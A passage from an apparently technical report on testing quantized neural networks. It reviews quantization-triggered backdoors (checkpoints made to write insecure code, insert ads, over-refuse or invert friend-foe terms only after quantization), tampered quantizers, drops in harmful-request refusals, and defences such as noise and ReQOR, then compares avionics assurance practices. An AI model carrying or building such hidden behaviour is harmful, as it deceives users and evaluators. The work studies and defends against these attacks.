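The exact verifier took hours to find an attack on a network of 890 neurons, which rules out the method for a language model with billions of weights. Researchers instead give the checkpoint and its quantized version the same prompts and compare the replies. Quantizing an ordinary model barely changes its average accuracy, but it changes many individual answers and sometimes how often the model refuses harmful requests. Other researchers have built checkpoints that behave well until they are quantized.

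### Changed answers behind a steady average

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied Clef, a Cloudflare model with 27 billion weights that picks one answer from a fixed list. On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit version got six fewer right than the original, a loss of 0.02 percentage points. But the two versions gave different answers to about 1,000 questions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. Both versions were wrong on the remaining 135 or so.

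Quantization does not cause every such difference. Blagojevich and Sunderland also changed the software that ran the model, changed the batch size, and restarted the server with identical settings. They repeated all the comparisons on 2,400 of the questions, for Clef and for a smaller model, Clef-flash.

| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion weights) | Clef (27 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to Q8_0 (8-bit) | 0.88% of answers | 1.04% of answers |
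| Quantized to FP8 (8-bit) | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| Quantized to Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| Quantized to NVFP4 (4-bit) | 5.79% | 5.67% |
| Largest effect of anything else | 0.83% | 0.92% |

The last row comes from restarting a server that ran the same NVFP4 model. If 1% of answers differ between a Q8_0 model and its checkpoint, that is little more than a restart can cause. The 4-bit effects are much larger.

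Other tasks give similar figures. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested models that judge which of two replies is better. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its judgments, but 94 went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.07 percentage points. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), 8-bit image classifiers that kept their accuracy still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions. Two versions of the same classifier, calibrated on different sets of 256 images, disagreed about as often.

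Most of the changed answers were close calls, as they were with compilers. In two of the models that *The Vulnerability Window* covers, more than 95% of the changes occurred where the original's preference was less than twice the typical disturbance from quantization. A developer can therefore use the checkpoint's scores to find the inputs most at risk of accidental changes, but an attacker need not limit deliberate changes to close calls.

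### Refusals

Accuracy tests are a poor guide to whether a quantized chat model still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. Seven of those nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample data to decide how to round, although only 11 of the 51 combinations used either method.

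| Model and method | Change in text-quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 points | −68.18 points |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |

The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply's meaning matches a reference answer. Kadadekar counted any rise as an improvement, but a jump of 8 points after quantization is a sign that the model has changed. A check that flagged changes of more than 2 points in either direction would have caught four of the nine cases, including the three largest drops in refusal, but it would have missed the AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B.

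Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization can make a model refuse more or less often. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, while its 4-bit version complied with 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance was not purely an improvement.

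Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The share of replies that went on to harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, as judged by another language model. Kaya also labelled a sample by hand and estimated a rise of 19.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4), so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

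The 8-bit versions were a useful control because they changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts in the second test, but in both directions and without a significant shift in the overall rates. A single prompt that the checkpoint refuses and the quantized model answers is therefore weak evidence that quantization has made the model less safe.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have the same effects. Kaya made six versions of each model with random errors of that size. On average, these errors shifted Qwen2.5-3B's rate by +0.4 points and Llama's by −1.1, far less than the real rounding errors did. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real error, both shifts changed direction, although neither reversed shift was statistically significant on its own. The effect on refusals thus depends on which way individual weights are rounded, which the number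 of bits doesn't determine.

Common quality checks can miss the effect too. Kaya made a version of Llama with only half the rounding error. It predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower.

Knowing the quantization method is not enough to predict a model's behaviour either. Refusals fell by 22.73 points in Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B but did not change significantly in Kaya's. The prompts differed, and the AWQ software probably did too. The data used during quantization may also affect refusals. *Q-resafe* (2025) tests for this by comparing models quantized with harmful examples, with examples that emphasize obedience, with ordinary examples, and with no further training. In both Kaya's and Kadadekar's studies, Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, changed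 refusals very little.

### Many checkpoints, one quantized model

Nobody designed those models to change. But an attacker could also exploit quantization, because so many checkpoints round to the same model. If each weight in a network of only 100 weights could take any of ten values and still round to the same number, 10¹⁰⁰ checkpoints would share one quantized form.

These checkpoints can behave differently, as the two small networks that gave opposite answers did, so a test that finds no problems in one of them does not show how the quantized model will behave.

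Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, state this formally. For a quantizer Q and a model M, they define the set

E(M) = { M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M) }

One proposition is that, among all full-precision models with the same quantized form as a given model, at least two behave differently on at least one input.

The proof varies one weight and keeps the others fixed. The weight must affect one of the model's output scores for some input, and it must be able to move slightly without changing how it is rounded. Moving it within that range changes the score, so two values of the weight give two models that produce different outputs but quantize to the same model.

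The proposition compares two full-precision models that share a quantized form. Because that form can match at most one of them, at least one of the two checkpoints must differ from its own quantized version, even if the quantizer works perfectly.

The proposition is mathematically modest, because the two models' scores might differ only in the tenth decimal place, which would change an answer only in a near-tie. It applies to Clef as much as to a sabotaged model. It does not show that any checkpoint that passes a developer's tests has a harmful quantized form, or that anyone could find one.

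The security conclusion therefore needs an experiment that produces a checkpoint which passes realistic tests but misbehaves often enough to matter once it is quantized. The misbehaviour also has to appear with the quantizer the user chooses, which the attacker may not know in advance.

### Checkpoints built to change

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that a large language model can be altered to appear safe at full precision but behave harmfully once quantized. Others had already done this with image classifiers. One of the altered models was StarCoder-3b, which writes computer code. At full precision, 82.6% of its code in a security test was free of the vulnerabilities tested for, compared with 70.5% for the unaltered model. After 8-bit quantization, the altered model's figure fell to 2.8%.

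The altered checkpoint also scored slightly higher than the original on a standard programming test, so a careful user might have preferred it. Its 8-bit version scored 19.8%, close to the original checkpoint's 20.2%, so a user who tested only the quantized model's programming ability would have noticed nothing wrong.

Other altered models refused up to 39.1% of harmless instructions after quantization, or mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7% of their replies. At full precision, both figures were below 1%. Quantization itself triggered the behavior, without any special word in the prompt. The user who quantizes such a model does so innocently, and the quantization software works as intended.

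*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended those experiments from simple rounding methods to nine formats in the GGUF family, whose scales are chosen more carefully to reduce rounding errors. Across three models, the largest differences between the checkpoint and the quantized model were 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusals of harmless requests. Q4_K_M was one of the nine formats, so its good record with ordinary models is no evidence that it is safe to use on a checkpoint from an untrusted source.

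An attacker can also tamper with the quantization software instead of the checkpoint. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports attack success rates of nearly 100% in most cases with this approach. Even perfect testing of the checkpoint would not reveal the backdoor, because it is added during quantization.

### Friend and foe

Dardini and colleagues tested two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, each with about 1.3 billion weights or fewer. They had each model translate military messages from English into Ukrainian and counted how often it swapped terms for friend and foe, for example by changing an enemy's position into an ally's. They also measured general translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely the wording matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100.

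| Model | Version | Friend-foe terms inverted | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 16-bit checkpoint | 0.00% | 22.87 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit (NF4) | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100 | 16-bit checkpoint | 0.00% | 33.42 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit (NF4) | 85.02% | 31.30 |

Testing the checkpoints for this fault found none, but the same test would have exposed it immediately in the quantized versions. The quality scores were a weaker warning, since the 4-bit M2M100 lost only about 2 BLEU points while inverting 85.02% of the terms. The other three quantized versions lost 5 to 6 points, which a strict acceptance test might have caught.

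These percentages are weak evidence of how such an attack would fare on real military messages. A language model generated the English text from templates, and NLLB-200, one of the two models tested, translated it into Ukrainian. The 1,000 test messages were generated the same way as the training data, but with different call signs and coordinates. Dardini and colleagues acknowledge that the regular wording may have made the behaviour easier to instil. They also didn't report how often ordinary quantized versions of the two models confuse friend and foe, though a rate near 80% would be very surprising.

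A second experiment involved political summaries written by two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. An automatic classifier rated the quantized models' summaries further to the right than the checkpoints' by 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift is measured relative to the checkpoints, so their own shift of zero doesn't show that they were neutral.

A user may use a different quantization method from the one the attacker prepared for. The researchers measured the effect of this mismatch by preparing checkpoints for 8-bit quantization and then applying other formats. NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits but round to different sets of values.

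| Model | 8-bit, as the attacker expected | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 83.99% inverted | 46.33% | 5.12% |
| M2M100 | 86.44% inverted | 5.46% | about 6.2% |

For NLLB-200, the attack kept more than half its strength under NF4 but almost disappeared under FP4. Both formats use 4 bits, so the number of bits alone does not determine how well the attack survives. For M2M100, both formats suppressed the attack, and in the two political models the intended bias disappeared under NF4.

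The paper also lists results for INT4, which match the FP4 results to three decimal places for all four models. Two different formats are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the paper may have tested one format under both names. If so, the comparison covers two 4-bit formats instead of three.

The other uncertainty is how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the whole process, since each comes from a single run and has no confidence interval. NLLB-200's inversion rate at 8 bits is 55.96% in the main experiment but 83.99% in the comparison of formats, and the paper does not explain this 28-point gap. Given a gap that large, the difference between M2M100's 83.32% and 85.02% means little.

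Switching quantization formats does not reliably defend against an attack, because an attacker can target several formats at once. The altered StarCoder-3b that Egashira and colleagues tested in 2024 produced secure code at most 7.2% of the time in each of the three formats they tried.

### Defences and what they assume

The most direct defence is to test the quantized model itself. Egashira and colleagues recommend this to users and to the sites that host models. Dardini and colleagues say it would have exposed the behaviour in all their experiments, but they knew what to look for. A tester who doesn't think of friend-foe terms might check only BLEU and approve the 4-bit M2M100.

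Comparing the quantized model's replies with the checkpoint's can help testers find faults they haven't specified in advance. However, the comparison only reveals a fault if at least one prompt elicits it, and ordinary quantization produces many harmless differences that could hide it. If an attacker has tampered with the quantization software, the misbehaviour may also depend on a trigger that none of the prompts contains.

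One way to remove the behaviour without finding it is to add small random numbers to the weights before quantizing them. Egashira and colleagues tried this on an altered version of Phi-2 whose 8-bit form wrote secure code 18.5% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the figure to 97.5%. Noise of 0.0001 raised it only to 32.6%, and noise of 0.01 reduced the model's score on a programming test from 43.6% to 13.8%. The user therefore has to find the right amount, which is hard without knowing what the attack does.

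*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) uses the full-precision checkpoint as the reference for repairing a quantized model. The method runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and records the input to each linear module, a part that multiplies its input by a table of weights. It feeds the same input to the full-precision version of that module and compares the two outputs. Using the same input separates the module's own rounding error from errors that earlier modules passed on.

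The differences tend to be largest in a few directions. ReQOR calculates a correction that makes the module follow the full-precision version in those directions, and stores it alongside the quantized weights. A full repair corrects every direction that the 50 prompts revealed, and a compact repair corrects at most 32 per module.

Seo and colleagues tested several defences on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, using three related attacks, three kinds of misbehaviour and three formats. They then tried a different kind of attack on a smaller set of cases. In the table, a success means the model did what the attacker wanted. The second column shows the worst average across the three formats for any combination of model, attack and misbehaviour. MMLU is a standard test of knowledge.

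| Defence | Worst success rate, three related attacks | Change in MMLU score | Average success rate, fourth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 0 | 68.17% |
| Random noise (0.001) | 10.89% | −2.68 to +0.72 points | 58.67% |
| QVec | 6.22% | −11.44 to −4.87 | 65.58% |
| QuantGuard | 63.00% | −0.30 to +1.41 | 69.42% |
| ReQOR, full | 11.34% | +0.89 to +3.20 | 0.33% |
| ReQOR, compact | 11.78% | +0.50 to +2.31 | 6.92% |

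QVec counteracts the shift in the weights that quantization causes. Like random noise, it has a setting that users would normally choose by measuring how often the attack still succeeds. QuantGuard adjusts which way each weight is rounded and doesn't need that measurement, but it took 1,000 sample prompts and a long optimization. Against the three related attacks, ReQOR's worst case was no better than that of random noise or QVec. However, it preserved the model's knowledge better and was the only method in the table that worked against the fourth attack.

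Quantization had reduced the average model size from 9.74 GiB at 32 bits to 2.81 GiB. The full repair raised it to 4.90 GiB, while the compact repair added only about 0.09 GiB.

ReQOR depends on the checkpoint behaving well, because it moves the quantized model back toward the checkpoint. Seo and colleagues excluded one altered Gemma model because its checkpoint already complied with 66.67% of harmful requests, so the repair would have restored harmful behaviour. The method also depends on harmless prompts revealing the important differences between the quantized model and the checkpoint. An attacker who knew about the defence might keep those differences small on ordinary text, but Seo and colleagues did not test such an attack.

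A mathematical guarantee would not depend on guessing the attacker's method. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that compressing a network cannot change its decision on an input if

lead > √2 × L × d

This resembles Murray's check for image classifiers, except that the weights change instead of the image. Here L limits how fast the scores can change with the weights, and d is the overall size of the weight change.

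They applied it to an image classifier whose backdoor became active after pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. For one image, the lead was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights made the right-hand side 1.61, which was less than the lead, so the decision was safe. At 11% it was 5.40 and the guarantee no longer applied, although the decision did not change until 17%.

The guarantee covers one input at a time, so a defender would need to know the exact input the attacker chose. It also requires a true upper limit for L, which Evans and Tanner only estimated. Finally, it applies only to very small changes in the weights. With their estimate of about 564 for L, the largest safe d is 0.0032. Spread evenly over the roughly 11 million weights of such a network, that is about one millionth per weight. If the largest weight in a group is 0.1, 8-bit rounding typically moves each weight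 by about 0.0002, which is about 200 times more than the guarantee allows.

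## Which practices carry over to neural networks and which do not

An avionics engineer can test a program without knowing who wrote it or how, so practices that consist of running the final product and keeping good records apply to neural networks with little change. Practices that depend on reading the code, or on the requirement that a compiler preserve its meaning, mostly do not carry over.

| Practice | What it achieves in avionics | Counterpart for a network | Same work? |
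|---|---|---|---|
| Test the executable on the target computer | Catches faults from the compiler, linker and processor | Test the deployed artifact on the chip and software that will run it | Yes |
| Record versions and options | Ties each result to one build | Also record the quantizer, calibration data and batch settings | Yes |
| Repeat verification after a change | Keeps the evidence current | Retest each new variant | Yes, at a higher cost |
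| Check the output of an untrusted tool | Removes the need to trust the compiler | Compare the deployed artifact with the checkpoint | Partly |
| Account for untraceable code | Finds instructions nobody asked for | None for weights | No |
| Measure structural coverage | Exposes missing tests and unintended code | Neuron coverage | No |
| Test against complete requirements | Shows that the program does its whole job | Requirements for a restricted use | Only for narrow tasks |
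| Qualify a tool | Lets engineers rely on its output | A qualified quantizer | Only for the arithmetic |

### Running, recording and rerunning

The practice that carries over best is testing software in the form that actually runs. A test for the friend-foe fault would have found it in the quantized translation models but not in the checkpoints they were made from. The target environment also matters as much as it does in avionics, since changing the batch size was enough to ruin one digit classifier. For a model served online, the target therefore includes the chip, the inference software and the batching.

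*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of requirement. Engineers can use the usual methods to verify that the program running the network is fast enough, deterministic and free from crashes, but they have to estimate the trained network's accuracy statistically.

Gariel and colleagues also list five things that determine a deterministic network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the network, and the input. Durand and colleagues, who worked at the same company, Xwing, argue that certification needs only the finished model and the test data. Those two are not enough for a quantized model. A usable record would also include the quantizer's version and settings, the calibration data, the compiler and its options, the inference software with its batch settings, and the hardware.

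A new quantizer version calls for new tests, just as a new compiler version does. When a programmer changes the fuel warning, engineers can work out which other functions use the changed code and retest only those. Network engineers cannot narrow their tests this way after quantization, because it changes nearly every weight at once and any of them may affect any answer.

Checking an untrusted tool's output carries over less completely. Avionics manufacturers check the compiler's work by testing the executable against its requirements. Neural network developers rarely have requirements detailed enough for that, so they instead compare the deployed model's outputs with the checkpoint's. This back-to-back testing readily finds a broken exporter or a wrong resizing routine, but it is worse at finding small differences between close copies.

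*DeepXplore* (2017) shows how hard it can be to find inputs on which two similar networks disagree. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, its search tool took 257 steps on average to find such an input. When they differed by 100 images it took 616, and when they differed by one it found none in 1,000 steps. An 8-bit model is also a close copy of its checkpoint, so if a search finds no disagreements between the two, there may still be rare ones.

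### Rounding is not compilation

A compiler that changes the observable behaviour of a correct program has a bug, so engineers checking a compiler look for any discrepancy. A quantizer discards information by design and can change a network's answers even when it works correctly. Engineers checking a quantized model therefore have to decide how much discrepancy to accept.

The contrast is a little less sharp than this suggests, because a programmer who lets GCC regroup sums also gives up exact results. But an avionics team can leave that option off, while a team that needs a 4-bit model has to accept rounding.

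The usual response is to state a tolerance in advance, as EASA's draft objectives require. This works well for the helicopter weight estimator, whose output is one number with a known limit on its error. A chatbot's replies have no such scale. "Cleared to land" and "not cleared to land" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, and two correct explanations of the same rule may share hardly any words.

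Developers can instead set tolerances on rates, for example by requiring that quantization lower the rate of refusing harmful requests by no more than one percentage point. All nine of the model versions in which Kadadekar found large drops in refusals would have failed this requirement. This tolerance limits how many more harmful requests the model answers, but not which ones. One extra answer in a hundred may be acceptable if the request was for an insult but not if it was for a bomb design.

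### Looking for untraceable code when nothing is traceable

The avionics rule on untraceable code works because most object code corresponds to something in the source, which leaves only a few instructions to investigate. In a network, no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Engineers who applied the rule literally would have to investigate every weight, so it would not help them decide which ones to investigate.

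Durand and colleagues point out that the weights come from the training data, so tracing a weight to a requirement would mean tracing the data to it. Engineers can do part of this. For example, if the model is required to work in fog, they can link that requirement to the foggy images in the training set, and notice if there are none. But they can't tell which weights those images changed, or whether quantization has undone the change.

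Some of the practice carries over at a coarser level. The program that runs the network is ordinary software, so engineers can examine its object code as usual. They can also compare the checkpoint's graph of operations with the deployed model's and ask for a reason for every added operation, such as a conversion between number formats. This comparison might expose an unexplained operation that the converter had inserted, but it would not expose the friend-foe attack, which needed only suitable weight values and no extra operations.

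### Neuron coverage

Of all these practices, structural coverage is the one researchers have tried hardest to adapt to neural networks, but they have not agreed on a counterpart. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. It first argued that ordinary code coverage is a weak measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. Ten random inputs executed every line of the Python code for all 15 networks in the study, but activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any of them. In the three large photograph classifiers, they activated no more than 1.5%.

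Coverage also seemed to reflect what a network was doing. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit activated about 74 neurons in common, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits. The tool, which aimed partly to increase coverage, found thousands of errors.

Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran the language model BERT on 5,000 ordinary inputs and measured coverage of 100% with a threshold of 0.25 and 83% with 0.75. Once coverage reaches 100%, it can't distinguish a good set of tests from a better one. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that faulty behaviour was still undetected at that point.

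Most later studies examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. Earlier researchers had found that adding adversarial images to a test set raised coverage, but *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed that almost any extra images do so. The study used a finer measure, which divides each neuron's range into sections and counts the sections reached. An initial set of 5,000 photographs gave 58.53% coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, and adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

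In a comparison of equal-sized test sets on nine combinations of network and dataset, neuron coverage generally did not track the share of tests that revealed errors. A measure of how unusual each input was relative to the training data did better on more than half of the combinations.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 test sets using a method designed to raise coverage. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with finding defects in only two of 64 results, and negatively in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images less natural. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated this kind of comparison with nine models. Searches that aimed for coverage found fewer defects than searches that followed the network's gradients, which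 indicate how its output responds to small changes in the input.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that in the early successes, the tools' search for adversarial inputs probably found the faults and produced high coverage as a by-product.

Ren and colleagues tested the idea on language models by adding small errors to texts. Changing "How" to "Htow" in one question did not change the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. They measured the share of neurons that went outside the range seen in training. For models like GPT-2 and Llama, the harmless changes raised this share by 21.6 percentage points and the harmful ones by 22.1. For T5-type models, the harmless changes raised it more than the harmful ones did. Across all the measures they tried, inputs that caused errors added only about 0.32% more coverage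 than harmless noise.

Coverage was better at detecting variety. For classification tasks, it ranked a varied test set above sets of near-copies in 26 of 33 cases. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) also found that jailbreak prompts and normal prompts produce significantly different coverage, which might help developers detect jailbreaks or choose which tests to run first.

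Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, question the assumption behind the variety test. Inputs that a person would call near-copies can be quite different for the network, so the supposedly correct ranking may be wrong.

The main criticism is of a newer measure that replaces thresholds with the spread of each neuron's outputs and how different neurons' outputs vary together. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing reduces the coverage. Its inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Running the 5 and −5 tests first gives 62.5, while running them last gives 100. In experiments, the order changed the total by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers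 can't use it to decide when to stop.

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, came closest to the avionics practice with four measures modelled on MC/DC. One requires, for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, a test in which the first neuron changes sign, the others in its layer keep theirs, and the second neuron changes sign as a result. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million such pairs. Chen, Yan and colleagues left the method out of their main study because it was too slow for large networks.

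The one good defence of neuron coverage is that ordinary code coverage may not correlate with finding defects either, as Harel-Canada and colleagues note, and avionics engineers still use it. But code coverage also helps them diagnose gaps, because they can read a statement that never runs and work out why. When a neuron never activates, nobody can tell why or what test to write next, and this would be true even if neuron coverage predicted faults well.

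### Models without complete requirements

Unlike the airport sign reader, which has a definite job, a general-purpose language model accepts any text, and people use it for jobs its developer never considered. The developer can write individual requirements, such as refusing to help make explosives, but can't show that the list is complete. Passing the tests for every listed requirement is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a fuel warning.

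One reply is to certify the model statistically for a restricted use. In Durand and colleagues' method, the manufacturer lists the conditions in which the network will operate, such as locations, weather and runway types, and how often each will occur. A hazard analysis then sets the highest acceptable failure rate. In their example, the system may miss the runway on no more than one approach in 10,000. A separate team tests the network on a certification set that the developers never see.

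The method does not depend on the network's internals, so it works equally well on a checkpoint and on its quantized version. But it only estimates a failure rate and does not prove that the network is correct on every input. An estimate may be enough for software whose failure would be major but not catastrophic.

A company could similarly restrict a language model, for example to questions about an airline's baggage rules. Deciding whether a question falls within those limits is harder than deciding whether there is fog, and may require another model, which can also be wrong. The estimated failure rate also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, which will be false when an attacker deliberately uses a known trigger phrase that the tests didn't include.

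### A table that corrects the network

For some systems, testers can establish more than a failure rate. Collision-avoidance software tells pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. A new generation chooses its advice from tables too large for current avionics computers. A neural network can approximate these tables in much less memory, but it gets some entries wrong.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct these errors with a second, smaller table. They run the network on every situation in the original table and store the right advice wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system checks the correction table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The combination therefore matches the original table on every listed situation, however poor the network is, though a worse network needs a larger correction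 table.

They built safety nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems:

| System | Situations | Network correct | Left for the correction table | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal advice | 2.15 million | 99.65% | About 7,500 | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical advice | 36.5 million | 97.77% | About 810,000 | 222.83 MiB |

A correction table is valid only for the network that produced the errors in it. If engineers later quantized the network, it would make some mistakes that are not in the table. They would have to repeat the sweep with the deployed artifact, preferably on the target computer. At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation processor, testing all 36.5 million situations would take about half an hour.

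The guarantee covers only the listed situations, and real aircraft are usually in situations that fall between them. The system uses the nearest listed situation, whereas the original software interpolates between neighbours, so their advice can still differ in flight.

The memory saving is also less certain than the correctness. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that table belongs to a larger system. For the two simplified systems they tested, a plain list with one byte of advice per situation would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than either safety net. They estimate that better encoding would shrink the vertical system's safety net to about 20 MiB, smaller than the 35 MiB list. The full horizontal system would have on the order of a billion situations in each part, and nobody has yet built a safety net of that size.

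The method requires a complete list of inputs with the right answers, which doesn't exist for photographs of runways or for prompts. Engineers can still limit what a network's output is allowed to do. Durand and colleagues surround their network with conventional software that monitors and bounds its output. A company whose chatbot issues refunds could have ordinary code reject any refund above $50, and verify that code by ordinary methods. This limit would hold for the checkpoint and for every quantized version, but it would not prevent harm from what a chatbot tells people.

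### What it would mean to qualify a quantizer

Qualifying a quantizer might involve the kind of work described in DO-330, the tool-qualification standard. Engineers state what the tool must do in their project, then verify that it does. When a tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, this work is about as demanding as verifying the software itself.

For simple rounding, the requirements are easy to write. The quantizer must calculate the step s by the stated formula, store the nearest integer q for each weight w, and change nothing else in the file. Engineers could even do without qualification by checking each output with a short independent program. As long as no weight lies outside the format's range, it would test whether

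|w − s × q| ≤ s / 2

For a weight of 0.26 and a step of 0.1, q = 3 represents 0.3, which differs from the weight by 0.04 and is within the limit of 0.05. The program would check all 7 billion weights of a model, so its result would not depend on a sample. This check is a form of translation validation, which means proving that one particular translation is right without proving that the tool always is. It would expose a quantizer that someone had altered to round weights the wrong way.

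Methods such as GPTQ are harder to check because they may round a weight to an integer other than the nearest one to offset an error elsewhere. The checker would have to repeat the whole calculation with the same calibration data.

But a quantizer that passes all these checks can still produce a harmful model. In Egashira and colleagues' insecure-code attack, the quantized model behaved harmfully even though the software rounded every number correctly. The software's specification covered only the numbers, not the model's behaviour. Engineers can use a correct compiler to infer how object code will behave from a verified source program, but correct rounding does not let them infer how a quantized model will behave from a verified checkpoint.

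A stricter specification might require the quantizer to preserve every checkpoint's behaviour within a tolerance. A quantizer that rounds checkpoints that behave differently to the same model cannot meet this requirement for an arbitrarily small tolerance. The two small networks that rounded to the same weights gave results of −0.46 and 1.06 on one input. These are 1.52 apart, so the output of their shared quantized model must differ from at least one of them by 0.76 or more. That model outputs 0.3, which is exactly 0.76 from each.

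A promise about behaviour therefore has to be limited to certain checkpoints, such as those from one developer's ordinary training process. Engineers could quantize and test many such checkpoints to learn how much the behaviour usually changes. This would be useful evidence about accidental errors but poor evidence about a checkpoint from a stranger, who could have searched for the case in which the quantizer does the most damage.

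Tool assurance in general has the same limitation, because it mainly addresses accidental errors rather than faults designed to escape the tests. Recording a tool's exact version and checking that nobody has altered its file protects against a tampered quantizer, but not against a checkpoint that someone has designed to exploit an unaltered one.

### Retesting every variant or comparing it with a tested one

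Qualification can't replace tests of the quantized model, so the number of variants affects how much testing is needed. Suppose a developer offers one checkpoint in five number formats, for four kinds of chip and three versions of the inference software, making 60 combinations. The developer could evaluate all 60 in full, or evaluate a few and show that the others behave almost the same.

Comparing two variants' answers saves the most work when judging answers takes more work than generating them. If both variants give the same answer to a question, the first grade applies to both, so graders need to look only at the answers that changed. If people had graded the answers in the Clef experiment, they would have had to look at only about 3% of them again after 4-bit quantization.

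This saves less work when the model writes long replies, because nearly every reply may then differ somewhere and need a new grade. Developers can use another language model to identify which differences matter, but they then rely on that model to do so correctly.

Small differences can also accumulate. If each of three updates stays within 0.1 of the version before it, the last can be 0.3 away from the version the developer tested. Each variant should therefore be close to a fully tested version, not just to its immediate predecessor.

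A sensible approach would be to evaluate each of the five quantized files in full on one combination of chip and software, then compare the other 55 combinations with the tested version of the same file. Quantization to 4 bits has changed refusal rates by tens of percentage points, so comparing average scores is not enough to check a quantized file. A change of chip or compiler does not alter the stored weights and normally has a much smaller effect, so engineers can set a tight tolerance and treat any larger difference as a likely bug, as the helicopter team did when one compiler option prevented an exact match.

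This division assumes that the developer trusts the checkpoint. The Columbia researchers' backdoored models changed their behaviour after being compiled with an unmodified compiler, so if a file's origin is unknown, even two builds with the same weights may need separate security tests. Offering fewer variants would reduce the amount of testing more reliably than any method of comparing them. But once a developer publishes a checkpoint, anyone can quantize it, and the developer's tests do not cover files that other people make.

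## Evidence for one quantized model: a worked example

This example uses an invented hospital with realistic numbers. The hospital wants a language model to answer staff questions about its procedures, and has evaluated the 16-bit version of an open model with 32 billion weights. The weights alone take up 64 gigabytes, but the graphics card in the hospital's server has only 48 gigabytes of memory. Its engineers therefore plan to run a 4-bit version, which needs about 16 gigabytes. Before any staff use it, the engineers assemble an evidence file showing what they will run, how they made it and how it performed.

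### Recording what will run

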